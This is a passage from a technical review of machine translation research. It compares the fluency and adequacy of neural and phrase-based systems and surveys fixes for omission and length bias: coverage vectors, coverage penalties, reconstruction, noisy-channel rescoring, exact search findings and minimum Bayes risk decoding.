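Fluency rose in every language, while adequacy hardly changed and fell slightly in German, though none of these differences reached statistical significance. In a separate side-by-side test, translators preferred the neural output most strongly in German, choosing it 80 percent of the time. A preference for a translation is therefore poor evidence that it is more faithful.

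Across the four languages, the neural output had 26 percent fewer errors of inflection and word order than the phrase-based output (2,490, down from 3,372). Omissions, additions and mistranslations fell by only 6 percent, from 2,328 to 2,179, so their share of all errors grew from 41 to 47 percent. The translators said the neural errors were harder to identify. They spent almost as long correcting the neural output as the phrase-based output, even though it needed fewer keystrokes.

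One English sentence was a question about what happens if a medical resident or student "wants to opt out of doing abortions". The phrase-based system's Greek translation had a verb that did not agree with its subject, but it kept the idea of an exemption. The neural system's translation was grammatical, but it was about someone who wants to choose to do abortions.

Annotators can struggle to agree on neural errors even when they can see the source text. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička and colleagues (2018) had two annotators mark errors in 100 sentences translated from English into Croatian, without knowing which system had produced each translation. The neural system's output had 71 percent fewer words with fluency errors and 28 percent fewer with accuracy errors than that of an ordinary phrase-based system. Accuracy errors made up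 more than half of the neural system's errors, compared with about a third of the phrase-based system's.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the phrase-based output and 0.51 for the neural output. Klubička and colleagues suspected that errors in more fluent text are less clear-cut and harder to detect. If so, people may undercount the errors in neural output, although a kappa based on 100 sentences is not very precise.

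### Did neural systems omit more?

The studies disagree about omissions. Koehn and Knowles estimated them for two German-to-English systems with the same BLEU score. They used a program to align each source word with the output and counted the words that had no counterpart. The neural system dropped 5.9 percent of 64,379 source words and the phrase-based system 3.5 percent. The table below puts their figures beside the manual counts. The studies define and count omissions differently, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

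| Study | Languages | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Brussel and colleagues | English to Dutch | 115 | 62 |
| Klubička and colleagues | English to Croatian | 35 | 49 |
| Castilho and colleagues | English to German | 126 | 84 |
| Castilho and colleagues | English to Greek | 48 | 57 |
| Castilho and colleagues | English to Portuguese | 53 | 58 |
| Castilho and colleagues | English to Russian | 194 | 163 |
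| Koehn and Knowles | German to English | 2,274 | 3,769 |

Neural systems omitted more content in four of the seven comparisons, and two of those differences were small. The warning that neural translation drops content therefore applied to some systems but not to neural translation in general. Google's neural system, a large commercial product, did much better than its phrase-based predecessor.

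Neural translation had its worst result in a specialised field, Chinese chemical patents. *Is Neural Machine Translation the New State of the Art?* (Castilho et al., The Prague Bulletin of Mathematical Linguistics, 2017) describes a test in which two reviewers checked 100 segments from a new neural system and from a system that the company Iconic had tuned for patents over several years. Omissions made up 37 percent of the neural system's errors and 8 percent of the older system's. Only 2 percent of the neural segments had no errors, against 25 percent of the older system's. Both systems had the same training data, but Iconic's combined statistical methods with rules and automatic corrections, so the neural system was compared with a much more mature one.

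Early neural systems were particularly weak on long sentences. Bentivogli and colleagues found that neural quality dropped faster than phrase-based quality beyond 35 words, although it stayed ahead. Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena found that phrase-based systems outperformed neural ones on sentences of more than about 40 words. Koehn and Knowles put the crossover at 60 tokens. In their data, neural output for sentences of 80 tokens or more was 14 percent shorter than the reference, so it had almost certainly lost content.

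By June 2017 Google seems to have largely overcome neural translation's problem with long sentences. In the Dutch study, 12 percent of the words in its neural output were wrong, both in sentences of at most 10 words and in those of at least 40. For the phrase-based system, the figure rose from 24 percent in the short sentences to 39 percent in the long ones.

### Unfamiliar text and small training sets

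Koehn and Knowles also tested systems on text unlike their training data. They trained separate neural and phrase-based German-to-English systems on legal texts, medical texts, software texts, the Koran and film subtitles, then tested every system on all five. The two methods were roughly level on the kind of text they were trained on, but the neural systems usually did worse on the other kinds. On legal text, for example, the neural system trained on medical texts scored 3.9 BLEU points, while its phrase-based counterpart scored 10.2. Neither score suggests a usable translation, so how the systems failed matters more than the difference in their scores.

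The researchers illustrated this with a line from a subtitle, *Schaue um dich herum*, "Look around you".

| Training data | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Law | "Sughum gravecorn." | "In order to implement dich Schaue." |
| Software | "Switches to paused." | "To Schaue by itself." |
| Koran | "Take heed of your own souls." | "And you see." |
| Subtitles | "Look around you." | "Look around you." |

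The neural system trained on the Koran produced a fluent sentence with almost no connection to the source. The phrase-based systems trained on law and software left German words in the output, which would alert any reader to a problem. There were exceptions, as the neural output "Sughum gravecorn" was obvious nonsense and the phrase-based error "And you see" was fluent. Koehn and Knowles were most concerned about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text, because invented content would mislead them.

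Single unfamiliar words had a similar effect. The verb *einkesselte*, "closed in on", was absent from the training data of the two systems with equal BLEU scores. The phrase-based system produced "police einkesselte him", and the neural system "police stabbed him". Overall, though, the neural system translated 60 percent of unknown words correctly, compared with 53 percent for the phrase-based system. Its method of building words from fragments often works but sometimes produces a fluent mistake.

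Neural systems also needed plentiful training data to outperform phrase-based ones. Koehn and Knowles trained English-to-Spanish systems of both kinds on increasing portions of a 386-million-word corpus. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU points and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system first scored higher with 24 million words, 25.7 to 24.7, and with the full corpus it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4.

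The test set began with "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". With the smallest training set, the neural system's Spanish translation meant "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With about 6 million words of training data, the translation was nearly right, except that it called the strategy Syrian instead of Republican. The second error is probably more dangerous, because a reader who knew the subject of the article would question the coordinating body but might well believe in a Syrian strategy.

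### How common wholly unrelated translations were

Examples like these cannot show how often such failures occur. In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) set out to measure this in 36 systems that translated TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. For each language, they trained a phrase-based and a neural system in each of three ways: on general text such as subtitles and news, on TED talks alone, and on general text followed by adaptation to TED talks.

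With 1,982 test segments per system, the researchers needed an automatic method. They classed a translation as fluently inadequate if its fluency score was above one threshold and its adequacy score below another. The fluency score depended on how probable each word was after the words before it, relative to how common the word is in general. For adequacy, they combined BLEU with a measure of shared meaning between the system's output *S* and the reference *R*:

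similarity(*S*, *R*) = [I(*S*) + I(*R*) − I(*S* ∪ *R*)] / I(*S* ∪ *R*)

Here *I* is the number of clusters that a program finds when it groups words with similar meanings, and *S* ∪ *R* is the pooled words of both sentences. The similarity is 1 if the sentences share all their content, because pooling then adds no clusters, and 0 if they share nothing.

Martindale and colleagues found that fluently inadequate translations made up less than 2 percent of every system's output, but the share was consistently higher for the neural systems, even among systems with similar BLEU scores. They thought the true rates were probably lower still, because the fluency score was crude. In a check against human ratings, people had judged only 61 percent of the translations that met its threshold to be fluent.

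That holds only for the extreme errors that the method can find. The researchers set the adequacy threshold using randomly mismatched pairs of sentences, so a translation counted as inadequate only if it had about as little in common with the reference as an unrelated sentence would. If the reference is *he does not go home*, the output is *he does go home*, and each word forms its own cluster, the similarity is (4 + 5 − 5) / 5, or 0.8, and the lost negation passes as adequate. Nearly all the omissions in the Dutch study would pass too. The 2 percent is an estimate for translations largely unrelated to the source, so fluent translations could get important details wrong more often than that.

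The neural Chinese system trained on general text had the highest rate, even with 36 million sentence pairs, so a large training set was not enough when the talks were unlike it. One Chinese sentence says that crow parents also teach their children such skills. The general neural system translated it as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". Adapting the systems to TED talks reduced such failures, much more for Chinese than for Korean. The adapted Chinese system translated the same sentence as "and their parents also taught their children how to do it". This conveys most of the meaning but omits the crows, and someone reading only the English would have no reason to suspect the omission.

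## Why neural systems skip or repeat source text

The crows may be missing because phrase-based and neural systems finish a sentence differently. A phrase-based decoder keeps a coverage record of which source words it has translated, and it cannot stop until it has covered them all. A neural decoder stops when it predicts the end-of-sentence marker, without checking whether any source words remain untranslated.

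### The record that neural systems lost

For *er geht ja nicht nach hause*, the phrase-based decoder's record of translated words starts as 000000. Translating *er* as "he" changes it to 100000, and translating *ja nicht* as "does not" changes it to 101100. The decoder then returns to *geht* (111100) and finishes with *nach hause* (111111). It cannot translate a marked word again, so the record prevents repetition as well as gaps.

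The record doesn't guarantee that the translation keeps the source's meaning. A word counts as covered once the decoder has used a phrase pair that contains it, so *ja* is covered here although no English word stands for it. A phrase table built from human translations might also contain a pair that renders *geht ja nicht* as "goes". This is probably how the phrase-based system that Koehn and Knowles tested could still drop source words. But a phrase-based system can omit a word only if some phrase pair already omits it, whereas a neural system can skip any word or a whole clause.

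At each step, an early neural decoder computes its attention weights from its current internal state and the source words. The state may carry some information about what the decoder has already translated, but the decoder keeps no explicit record of which source words it has covered. It can therefore attend to a word again and repeat its translation, or never attend to a word and leave it out.

### A coverage vector for attention

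Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to give the network a list of the source words it had already translated. In one of their examples, a Chinese sentence about airports that were forced to close, an ordinary neural system translated *guānbì* ("close") twice and left out *bèipò* ("were forced to").

Their method attaches a coverage value to each source word. The value starts at zero and grows whenever the word receives attention. In the simpler version, the coverage of source word *i* after output word *j* is

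Cᵢ,ⱼ = Cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁ + pᵢ,ⱼ / Φᵢ

Here pᵢ,ⱼ is the attention weight on source word *i* when the network produces output word *j*. The divisor Φᵢ is the source word's fertility, the number of output words it should produce. Fertility comes from the early statistical models. Suppose *nicht* should become "does not" and receives a weight of 0.7 when the network produces "does". Without fertility, coverage is 0.7, and the network may treat *nicht* as mostly translated. With a fertility of 2, coverage is 0.35, so the network is more likely to return to it for "not". The network predicts each word's fertility before decoding starts. The researchers capped it at 2, although *bèipò* becomes three English words in their own example.

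Coverage then feeds back into attention. An ordinary system scores each source word using the decoder's state *s* and the encoder's representation *h* of the word. The new system adds a third term:

scoreᵢ,ⱼ = *v* · tanh(*W* sⱼ₋₁ + *U* hᵢ + *V* Cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

The network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so lowering the weight of a finished word raises the weights of the others. The network learns the values in *V* from ordinary translation examples, along with its other parameters, and no built-in rule makes high coverage lower the score. In the more elaborate version, the coverage of each word is a list of ten numbers, which a small recurrent network updates at every step. This added about 0.1 million parameters to a system with 84.3 million.

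Tu and colleagues trained their systems on 1.25 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. Two evaluators judged translations of 200 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. The table compares the original system with the ten-number version.

| | Without coverage | With coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Source words omitted | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Source words translated repeatedly | 4.5% | 2.7% |
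| Adequacy | 3.06 | 3.28 |
| Fluency | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| BLEU (full test sets) | 28.32 | 30.14 |

Omissions fell by a third and repetitions by 40 percent, which is good evidence that the missing record was part of the problem. But the improved system still omitted one source word in six. The evaluators did not count omissions in phrase-based output, so the experiment cannot show how much the new method narrowed the gap between neural and phrase-based systems.

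Most of the omissions came from long sentences, in which the original system ignored whole clauses. In one example, a basketball player named Jordan averaged 24.3 points this season and had surgery three weeks ago, and his team had since won four games and lost eight. The original system omitted the team entirely. With coverage, the translation ended "with a team in the period of 4 to 8". The researchers counted this as a repair, and the clause does now have a counterpart in the English, but the translation doesn't make clear that the team lost most of those games.

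### Google's coverage penalty

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) also listed skipped source text as a basic weakness of neural translation, alongside slow computation and trouble with rare words. They wrote that neural systems sometimes "fail to completely 'cover' the input, which can result in surprising translations".

Their remedy left the network as it was and changed how the search ranks candidate translations. The score of a candidate is its log probability, adjusted for length, plus a coverage penalty:

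β Σᵢ log(min(Σⱼ pᵢ,ⱼ, 1))

For each source word *i*, the program adds up the attention it received over the whole output. A total of 1 or more contributes log 1, which is zero. A total of 0.5 contributes about −0.7, and a total of 0.05, meaning the word received almost no attention, contributes about −3.0.

Google set β to 0.2, so the ignored word lowers the candidate's score by about 0.6. Leaving aside the length adjustment, this multiplies the candidate's probability by 0.55. If "he goes home" ignores *nicht* and "he does not go home" covers every source word, the incorrect version wins only if the network gives it at least 1.8 times the probability of the correct one. Under the phrase-based rule, an incomplete translation could not win at any probability. The penalty also does nothing to prevent repetition, because attention to a source word beyond a total of 1 has no effect on the score.

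On an English-to-French development set, adding the penalty raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. The length adjustment alone raised it to 31.2, so much of the benefit may have come from longer output. Wu and colleagues did not report whether omissions became rarer. They found that both adjustments made hardly any difference after they refined the network with reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole translations for resembling the reference. They attributed this to the refined network having already learned to attend to the full source sentence.

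### Reconstructing the source

Coverage totals record where the network looked, which is only indirect evidence of what it translated. A more direct test is whether someone could recover the source from the translation. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, added a second decoder, the reconstructor, which tries to reproduce the Chinese sentence from the internal states of the first. Training then maximizes

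log P(*e* | *f*) + λ log R(*f* | *s*)

where *R* is the probability of reproducing the source *f* from the decoder states *s*, and λ, set to 1, balances the two terms. If the states hold no trace of a source word, the reconstructor will struggle to produce it, so training favours states that retain the whole sentence. The same score later helps choose among finished candidates, where it also counteracts the preference for very short output that appears in wide searches.

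In two evaluators' ratings of 200 translations, the reconstruction score had a correlation of about 0.5 with adequacy and 0.3 with fluency, which suggests that it measures something close to adequacy. Reconstruction cut omissions from 18.2 to 16.2 percent of source words and repetitions from 3.9 to 2.4 percent. It reduced omissions much less than the coverage vector did, though the starting system was also better. Adding reconstruction to a system with coverage raised BLEU from 31.89 to 33.44. Training with reconstruction took almost twice as long.

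The reconstructor reads the decoder's states rather than the translated words, so a network could store *nicht* in its states, allow the source to be reconstructed, and still write "he goes home". *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports something similar. In early trials the reconstruction error soon fell almost to zero, and the researchers suspected that the decoder might simply be memorizing the input. They switched to reconstructing the source from the translated words. Training the two parts together from the beginning can also lower translation quality. *English-Japanese Neural Machine Translation with Encoder-Decoder-Reconstructor* (2017) reports a BLEU score of 26.04 with this approach, but 30.76 when the reconstructor was added to an already trained system.

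### Rescoring with a reverse model

Reconstructing the source from the finished translation brings back the translation model of Brown's statistical formula, P(*f* | *e*). A second neural system, trained in the opposite direction, can supply this term. The first system proposes a list of candidates, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

log P(*e* | *f*) + λ₁ log P(*f* | *e*) + λ₂ log P(*e*)

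As in Brown's formula, the last term is the language model, and the middle one should count against "he goes home".

*The Neural Noisy Channel* (2016) describes how a network can learn to rely on the beginning of an output and neglect the source when that beginning makes the next word highly predictable. A reverse model is meant to prevent this failure. It cannot neglect the source in this way because it has to predict the source.

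In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) tested the approach on Transformers with lists of 50 candidate translations and reported the results as BLEU scores.

| | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system alone | 34.5 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| With reverse model | 35.1 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
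| With language model | 36.0 | 29.4 | 24.9 |
| With both | 37.7 | 30.5 | 25.6 |

The reverse model achieved little by itself. It mainly helped by letting the system use a strong language model safely. Without it, a heavy weight on fluency could favour good sentences that no longer matched the source. The statistical formula had the same balance between fluency and faithfulness built in.

Competitors at WMT adopted the method widely. Yee and colleagues note that the top entries in four language directions used it in 2019, and according to *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020), Facebook used it to select all the translations it entered the following year. The method requires two extra models and many candidates per sentence, which is a lot of computation for a public translation service.

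Rescoring can only choose among the candidate translations on the list, so it cannot restore a clause that all of them lack. The reverse model is also a fluent neural system, and can predict an easily guessed source word even when the candidate omits it. Rescoring therefore penalizes an omission least when the missing word is easiest to guess. The WMT results are overall scores, which do not show how many omissions rescoring removed.

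### Attention as evidence of what was translated

The coverage vector and Google's penalty both assume that a source word has received attention if and only if the network has translated it. Koehn and Knowles tested this by comparing attention weights with the word links found by a conventional alignment program. In five of six systems, the source word with the most attention matched the program's link for 73 to 78 percent of output words. In the German-to-English system, the figure was only 14.9 percent, which they could not explain. In the example they printed, attention was consistently one word off, although the system translated well.

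Attention does not only mark the word being translated. A network that is translating a verb may also need information from its subject and object. It might give *nicht* plenty of attention while choosing "goes", and Google's penalty would then miss the error if the translation left out "not". The penalty could also treat a translated word as skipped. The encoder mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's representation, so the network can translate a word while giving it little attention. Tu and colleagues acknowledged that an attention weight is not the proportion of a word that the system has translated. When they added a training penalty to make each word's total attention match its fertility, the alignments improved slightly but the translations got worse.

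Transformers made the assumption harder to defend. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) points out that coverage methods need a single table of attention weights between source and output. A Transformer has many such tables across several layers, with no obvious one to add up. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that the weights rest mainly on uninformative source tokens. The network seems to use those tokens to control how much a prediction depends on the source versus the output so far. The weights therefore help explain a prediction, but adding them up would give a poor record of which words the system had translated.

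Explicit coverage probably also disappeared because it had become less useful. Google had already found that its benefit nearly vanished in a better-trained network, and Transformers translated better than the recurrent systems it was designed to fix. Most large language models lack a separate encoder, and their attention covers the instruction, the source and the output together.

Researchers now mostly apply the idea of coverage outside the translating network. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (2024) trains a language model to prefer translations in which an alignment program finds more of the source covered. *M²PO* (2025), which proposes a rival training method, notes that such constraints often lower general quality scores such as COMET. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026), Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich check coverage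 after translation by looking for source words with no close match in meaning anywhere in the output.

### Omissions by language models

Recent evidence suggests that current models seldom drop content from short passages but still do so in long documents. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested models on the classical Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Every system omitted content in fewer than 5.4 percent of cases and under-translated it, which the paper counted separately, in fewer than 7 percent. DeepSeek-R1, however, mistranslated something in 52.7 percent of cases. The main problem on this difficult text was misunderstanding the source, which a coverage record would not fix.

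The choice of model can matter a great deal. In *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of English translations of Buddhist texts in Pali, omission or truncation was the most common type of major error. Grok 4.3 had 48 such errors, while GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind among the high-drift passages, which looked most suspicious. Because the audit concentrated on suspicious passages, it cannot give an overall omission rate.

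The failure that Tu and colleagues saw in long sentences returns with longer inputs. *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents* (2025) found that translating each of the ten longest documents in a single request produced text clearly shorter than the human translations, a sign of missing content. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) attributes much of the drop in quality on longer inputs to omission and over-translation. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) cites 2025 findings that even strong commercial models omit significant content from very long documents.

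Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc2FRC*, describe whole-document translation as still prone to repeated phrases and to quality that declines as the text goes on. They address this by dividing the document into chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. Even without further training, translating in chunks raised the BLEU score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 25.9 to 30.0 on talks translated out of English. It made almost no difference on talks translated into English (35.5 and 35.4).

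Splitting a document into chunks restores a coarse version of the record that phrase-based systems keep of which source words they have translated. The program that sends out the chunks can mark each one as done and keep running until all of them have been translated. Within a chunk, the model still stops when it predicts the end marker, so a missing sentence or a lost *nicht* can go unnoticed.

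## What the models rate as the most probable translation

A translation program searches for the output to which its network gives the highest probability. In phrase-based systems, searching more thoroughly by widening the beam of partial translations usually improved quality, with steady but shrinking gains. Koehn and Knowles tested wider beams in Edinburgh's 2016 neural systems for eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality rose at first and then fell, mainly because the translations got shorter. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

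Two kinds of error can explain a bad translation. In a search error, the program fails to find the most probable output, called the mode. In a model error, the network gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. A wider beam reduces search errors, so if it also lowers quality, the search errors must have been hiding model errors.

### Exact search and the empty translation

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a way to eliminate search errors. A program cannot check every possible output, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe. But each new token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows.

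The program first runs an ordinary beam search. Suppose this finds a complete translation with a probability of 0.012. The program then explores the alternatives token by token and stops extending any partial translation whose probability has dropped below 0.012. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold. Once nothing is left to explore, the most probable translation found must be the mode.

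Stahlberg and Byrne applied this to a Transformer that translated 2,169 English news sentences into German. Greedy search, in the first row, keeps only the most probable token at each step.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the network's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence marker. This was true of nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger Transformer did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8 percent of sentences. For a recurrent system, the figure was 47.7 percent.

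An empty translation can be more probable than a correct one even when the network gives every correct token a high probability. Suppose a correct translation has 20 tokens and the network gives each one a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. If the network gives the end marker a probability of 0.02 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. The cumulative probability of the correct translation drops below 0.02 at the 18th token.

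A narrow beam avoids the problem by accident. At the first step, several possible opening words are likely to be more probable than the end marker, so the program drops the empty translation before the longer candidates become less probable than it. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, give a real example, a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, yet by the third step the correct translation had become less probable than the empty one. A beam of 10 would discard the empty translation immediately, while a beam of 1,000 could keep it long enough for it to be chosen as the output.

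Exact search showed that the networks' probabilities were a poor guide to adequacy. It returned an empty translation for 51.8 percent of sentences, but that is not an error rate for any system that people used. Neither greedy search nor the beam of 10 produced any empty translations, and a blank is the easiest error for a reader to notice. The result also doesn't measure how often a deployed system loses a clause or a *nicht*, because deployed systems search narrowly or sample, and often correct for length. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work, which they found highly unsatisfactory.

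### Length bias and its corrections

Murray and Chiang blamed the way a network builds up a translation's probability one token at a time. The probabilities of all possible continuations of a given beginning must add up to 1, so a network that gives a beginning too much probability cannot correct the excess later.

They illustrate this with a toy system that translates the French *un hélicoptère* word by word. The system gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. After "a", it splits the 0.6 equally among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", so each translation has a probability of 0.2. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", so "an autogyro" has a probability of 0.4. This makes it the mode, although "a" was the better start. The end marker is the extreme case, because nothing can follow it and its probability is never divided.

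If this is right, favouring longer outputs should prevent most of the damage from wide beams. Murray and Chiang tested two corrections. Length normalization divides the log probability by the number of tokens. In the 20-token example, the correct translation then scores log 0.8, or −0.22, far above the empty one at log 0.02, or −3.9. The other correction, a word reward, adds a fixed bonus for each output word, which they tuned on about 1,000 sentences. These are their results for Russian to English.

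| | BLEU, beam of 10 | BLEU, beam of 1,000 | Length relative to reference, beam of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24.9 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalization | 26.2 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

With the widest beam and no correction, 37.3 percent of the outputs were empty. Both corrections removed nearly all of the loss. The results for the beam of 10 matter more for real use because that is an ordinary setting. The uncorrected output was 10 percent shorter than the reference translations, so a mild form of the bias was present there too. The word reward reduced the gap to 2 percent.

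Stahlberg and Byrne doubted that such corrections fix the underlying problem. When they required outputs to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable translations were only slightly longer than that. With length normalization, exact search produced translations of about the right length, but it scored 36.4 BLEU on the sentences they could test, while ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 scored 37.0. When they gave exact search the length of the reference, it scored 37.9, so the most probable translation of the right length was a good one by BLEU.

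A length correction is an imprecise way to improve faithfulness. A coverage penalty at least depends on which source words received attention, but a word reward depends only on the number of words in the output, so "he goes back home now" gets the same bonus as "he does not go home".

### Label smoothing and noisy training data

Neither correction explains why the network gives the end marker so much probability. One possible cause is label smoothing, a common technique for training Transformers. It lowers the training target for the correct next token from 1 to, for example, 0.9, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, each gets about 0.000003, including the end marker at the start of a sentence. A translation of 57 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each is even less probable than that, so an empty translation can be rated above it.

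Smoothing cannot be the whole explanation. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained Transformers without it and drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence. Depending on the language direction, between 2.8 and 33.3 percent of the sentences had at least one empty translation. If the empty translation had a probability of only 0.000003, about 0.3 percent of the sentences would have had one.

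Bad training examples are another possible cause. Collections of translated text contain some pairs in which the translation is missing, cut off or just a copy of the source. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argued in *MAP's not dead yet* that a few such pairs would make the most probable translation a bad one even if the network learned its data perfectly. Suppose a long sentence has a million equally good translations, and one training pair in a thousand has an empty translation. A perfect network gives each good translation a probability of about one in a million and the empty one a probability of one in a thousand. The empty translation is then about a thousand times more probable than any good one, although 999 out of 1,000 random draws would be good.

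Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on a public Chinese-to-English system and found that the most probable translation was empty for 57.7 percent of sentences. This happened more often with longer sentences, even though the network gave the empty output a lower probability as sentences got longer. Their account predicts both trends, because a longer sentence has many more acceptable translations, so the probability of each one falls faster than that of the empty output. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Ott and colleagues, in which wide searches went wrong more often after the training data was supplemented with pairs whose translation copied the source. This is more direct evidence that noisy data can cause such failures, though it concerns copies rather than empty outputs.

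### Whether the mode is worth finding

Eikema and Aziz thought researchers were blaming the network for a fault in their own use of it. A network spreads its probability over an enormous number of translations, so the most probable one may not represent the rest well. They supported this with their random samples from systems that translated between English and either German, Nepali or Sinhala.

For the German test sentences, the 1,000 samples together accounted for only 7 to 9 percent of the total probability. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had very little training data, they accounted for less than 1 percent. All 1,000 samples were different for 46.7 percent of the sentences translated from English to German and 87.3 percent of those translated from Sinhala to English. The translation that beam search had chosen appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the German test sentences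 and for only 4.8 to 8.4 percent of the Nepali and Sinhala ones.

On text similar to the training data, the samples also resembled human translations more than the beam search output did, in length and in their words and word pairs. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the networks had learned much about translation and that searching for the most probable translation at least partly caused the short outputs. They accepted that the most probable translation under their own systems might often be empty.

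A random sample is still a poor translation. On the test sentences, single samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, an automatic score that works for individual sentences, compared with 28.6 for beam search. A mode can also have a low probability and still be a good translation. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translation had a tiny probability but was nearly always fluent and relevant to the source, as long as the length left room for a full sentence. The two arguments fit together fairly well. Good translations split the probability between them, so a bad output with no close variants can be the most probable.

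### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If good translations resemble each other and bad ones tend to be isolated, a program can look for the translation that has most in common with the others. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this. Researchers had used it with statistical systems since 2004, and Eikema and Aziz adapted it to random samples from a neural one. The program draws *S* translations y₁, …, y_S and picks the candidate *h* with the highest average similarity to them:

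ĥ = argmax over *h* of (1/*S*) Σₛ u(*h*, yₛ)

The similarity measure *u* can be any score normally used to compare a translation with a human reference, such as METEOR or COMET. The samples replace the reference. They are usually also the candidates, so 30 samples require about 900 comparisons.

This example uses three candidate translations of *er geht ja nicht nach hause*, with invented probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, the similarity of two sentences is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both.

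| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He goes home | 0.05 | 0.33, 0.29 | 0.31 |
| He does not go home | 0.04 | 0.33, 0.83 | 0.58 |
| He does not go back home | 0.03 | 0.29, 0.83 | 0.56 |

A search for the most probable output would return "he goes home". MBR returns "he does not go home", because the two negative sentences raise each other's scores. An empty translation would score zero because it shares no words with the others.

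With METEOR as the measure and 30 samples, Eikema and Aziz's results depended on the amount of training data. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, MBR averaged 26.0, against 24.3 for beam search. On the German test sentences, it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 against 37.1. The comparison somewhat favors MBR, since Eikema and Aziz used METEOR both to choose its translations and to score them.

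Learned metrics such as COMET later made the method much stronger. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) cites several studies in which people consistently preferred translations chosen by MBR and similar methods to greedy output and random samples. These methods require considerable computation. In *When is more search useful?* (2026), Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins generated 1,024 candidates per sentence with small language models. With a 2-billion-parameter translation model, 128 candidates were enough to achieve nearly all of the available improvement for about 60 percent of sentences, but the rest kept benefiting from more.

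### When the metric misses the error

MBR chooses by a metric's similarity scores instead of the network's probability, so an error that barely changes those scores can survive. Suppose the three candidates are "he isn't going home", "he is not going home" and "he is going home". The first two are correct, but by the same word count the averages are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70, so the program picks the third, which reverses the meaning. It overlaps well with both of the others, which overlap less with each other because they express the negation differently. Learned metrics would treat "isn't" and "is not" as equivalent, but they miss other errors. If most of the samples contain the same mistake, MBR chooses that mistake whatever the metric.

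The usual automatic metrics can hide this, because a system that selects its output with COMET will score well on COMET whether or not its translations are more faithful. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that the 2025 WMT competition's automatic scores might favour entries that used MBR or quality estimation to choose among candidates, and said that the official ranking would use human judgments.

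Metrics are also poor at choosing among good candidates. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 198 English texts, each with eight Chinese translations from different systems that people had already scored. Six standard metrics picked the best of the eight 14 to 18 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which compared the translations two at a time, picked it 20 to 22 percent of the time, and about 36 percent in a similar test with Russian. The test covers overall quality and doesn't measure faithfulness errors separately, but it suggests that choosing from a larger pool is only as reliable as the metric or model making the choice.

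### Large language models

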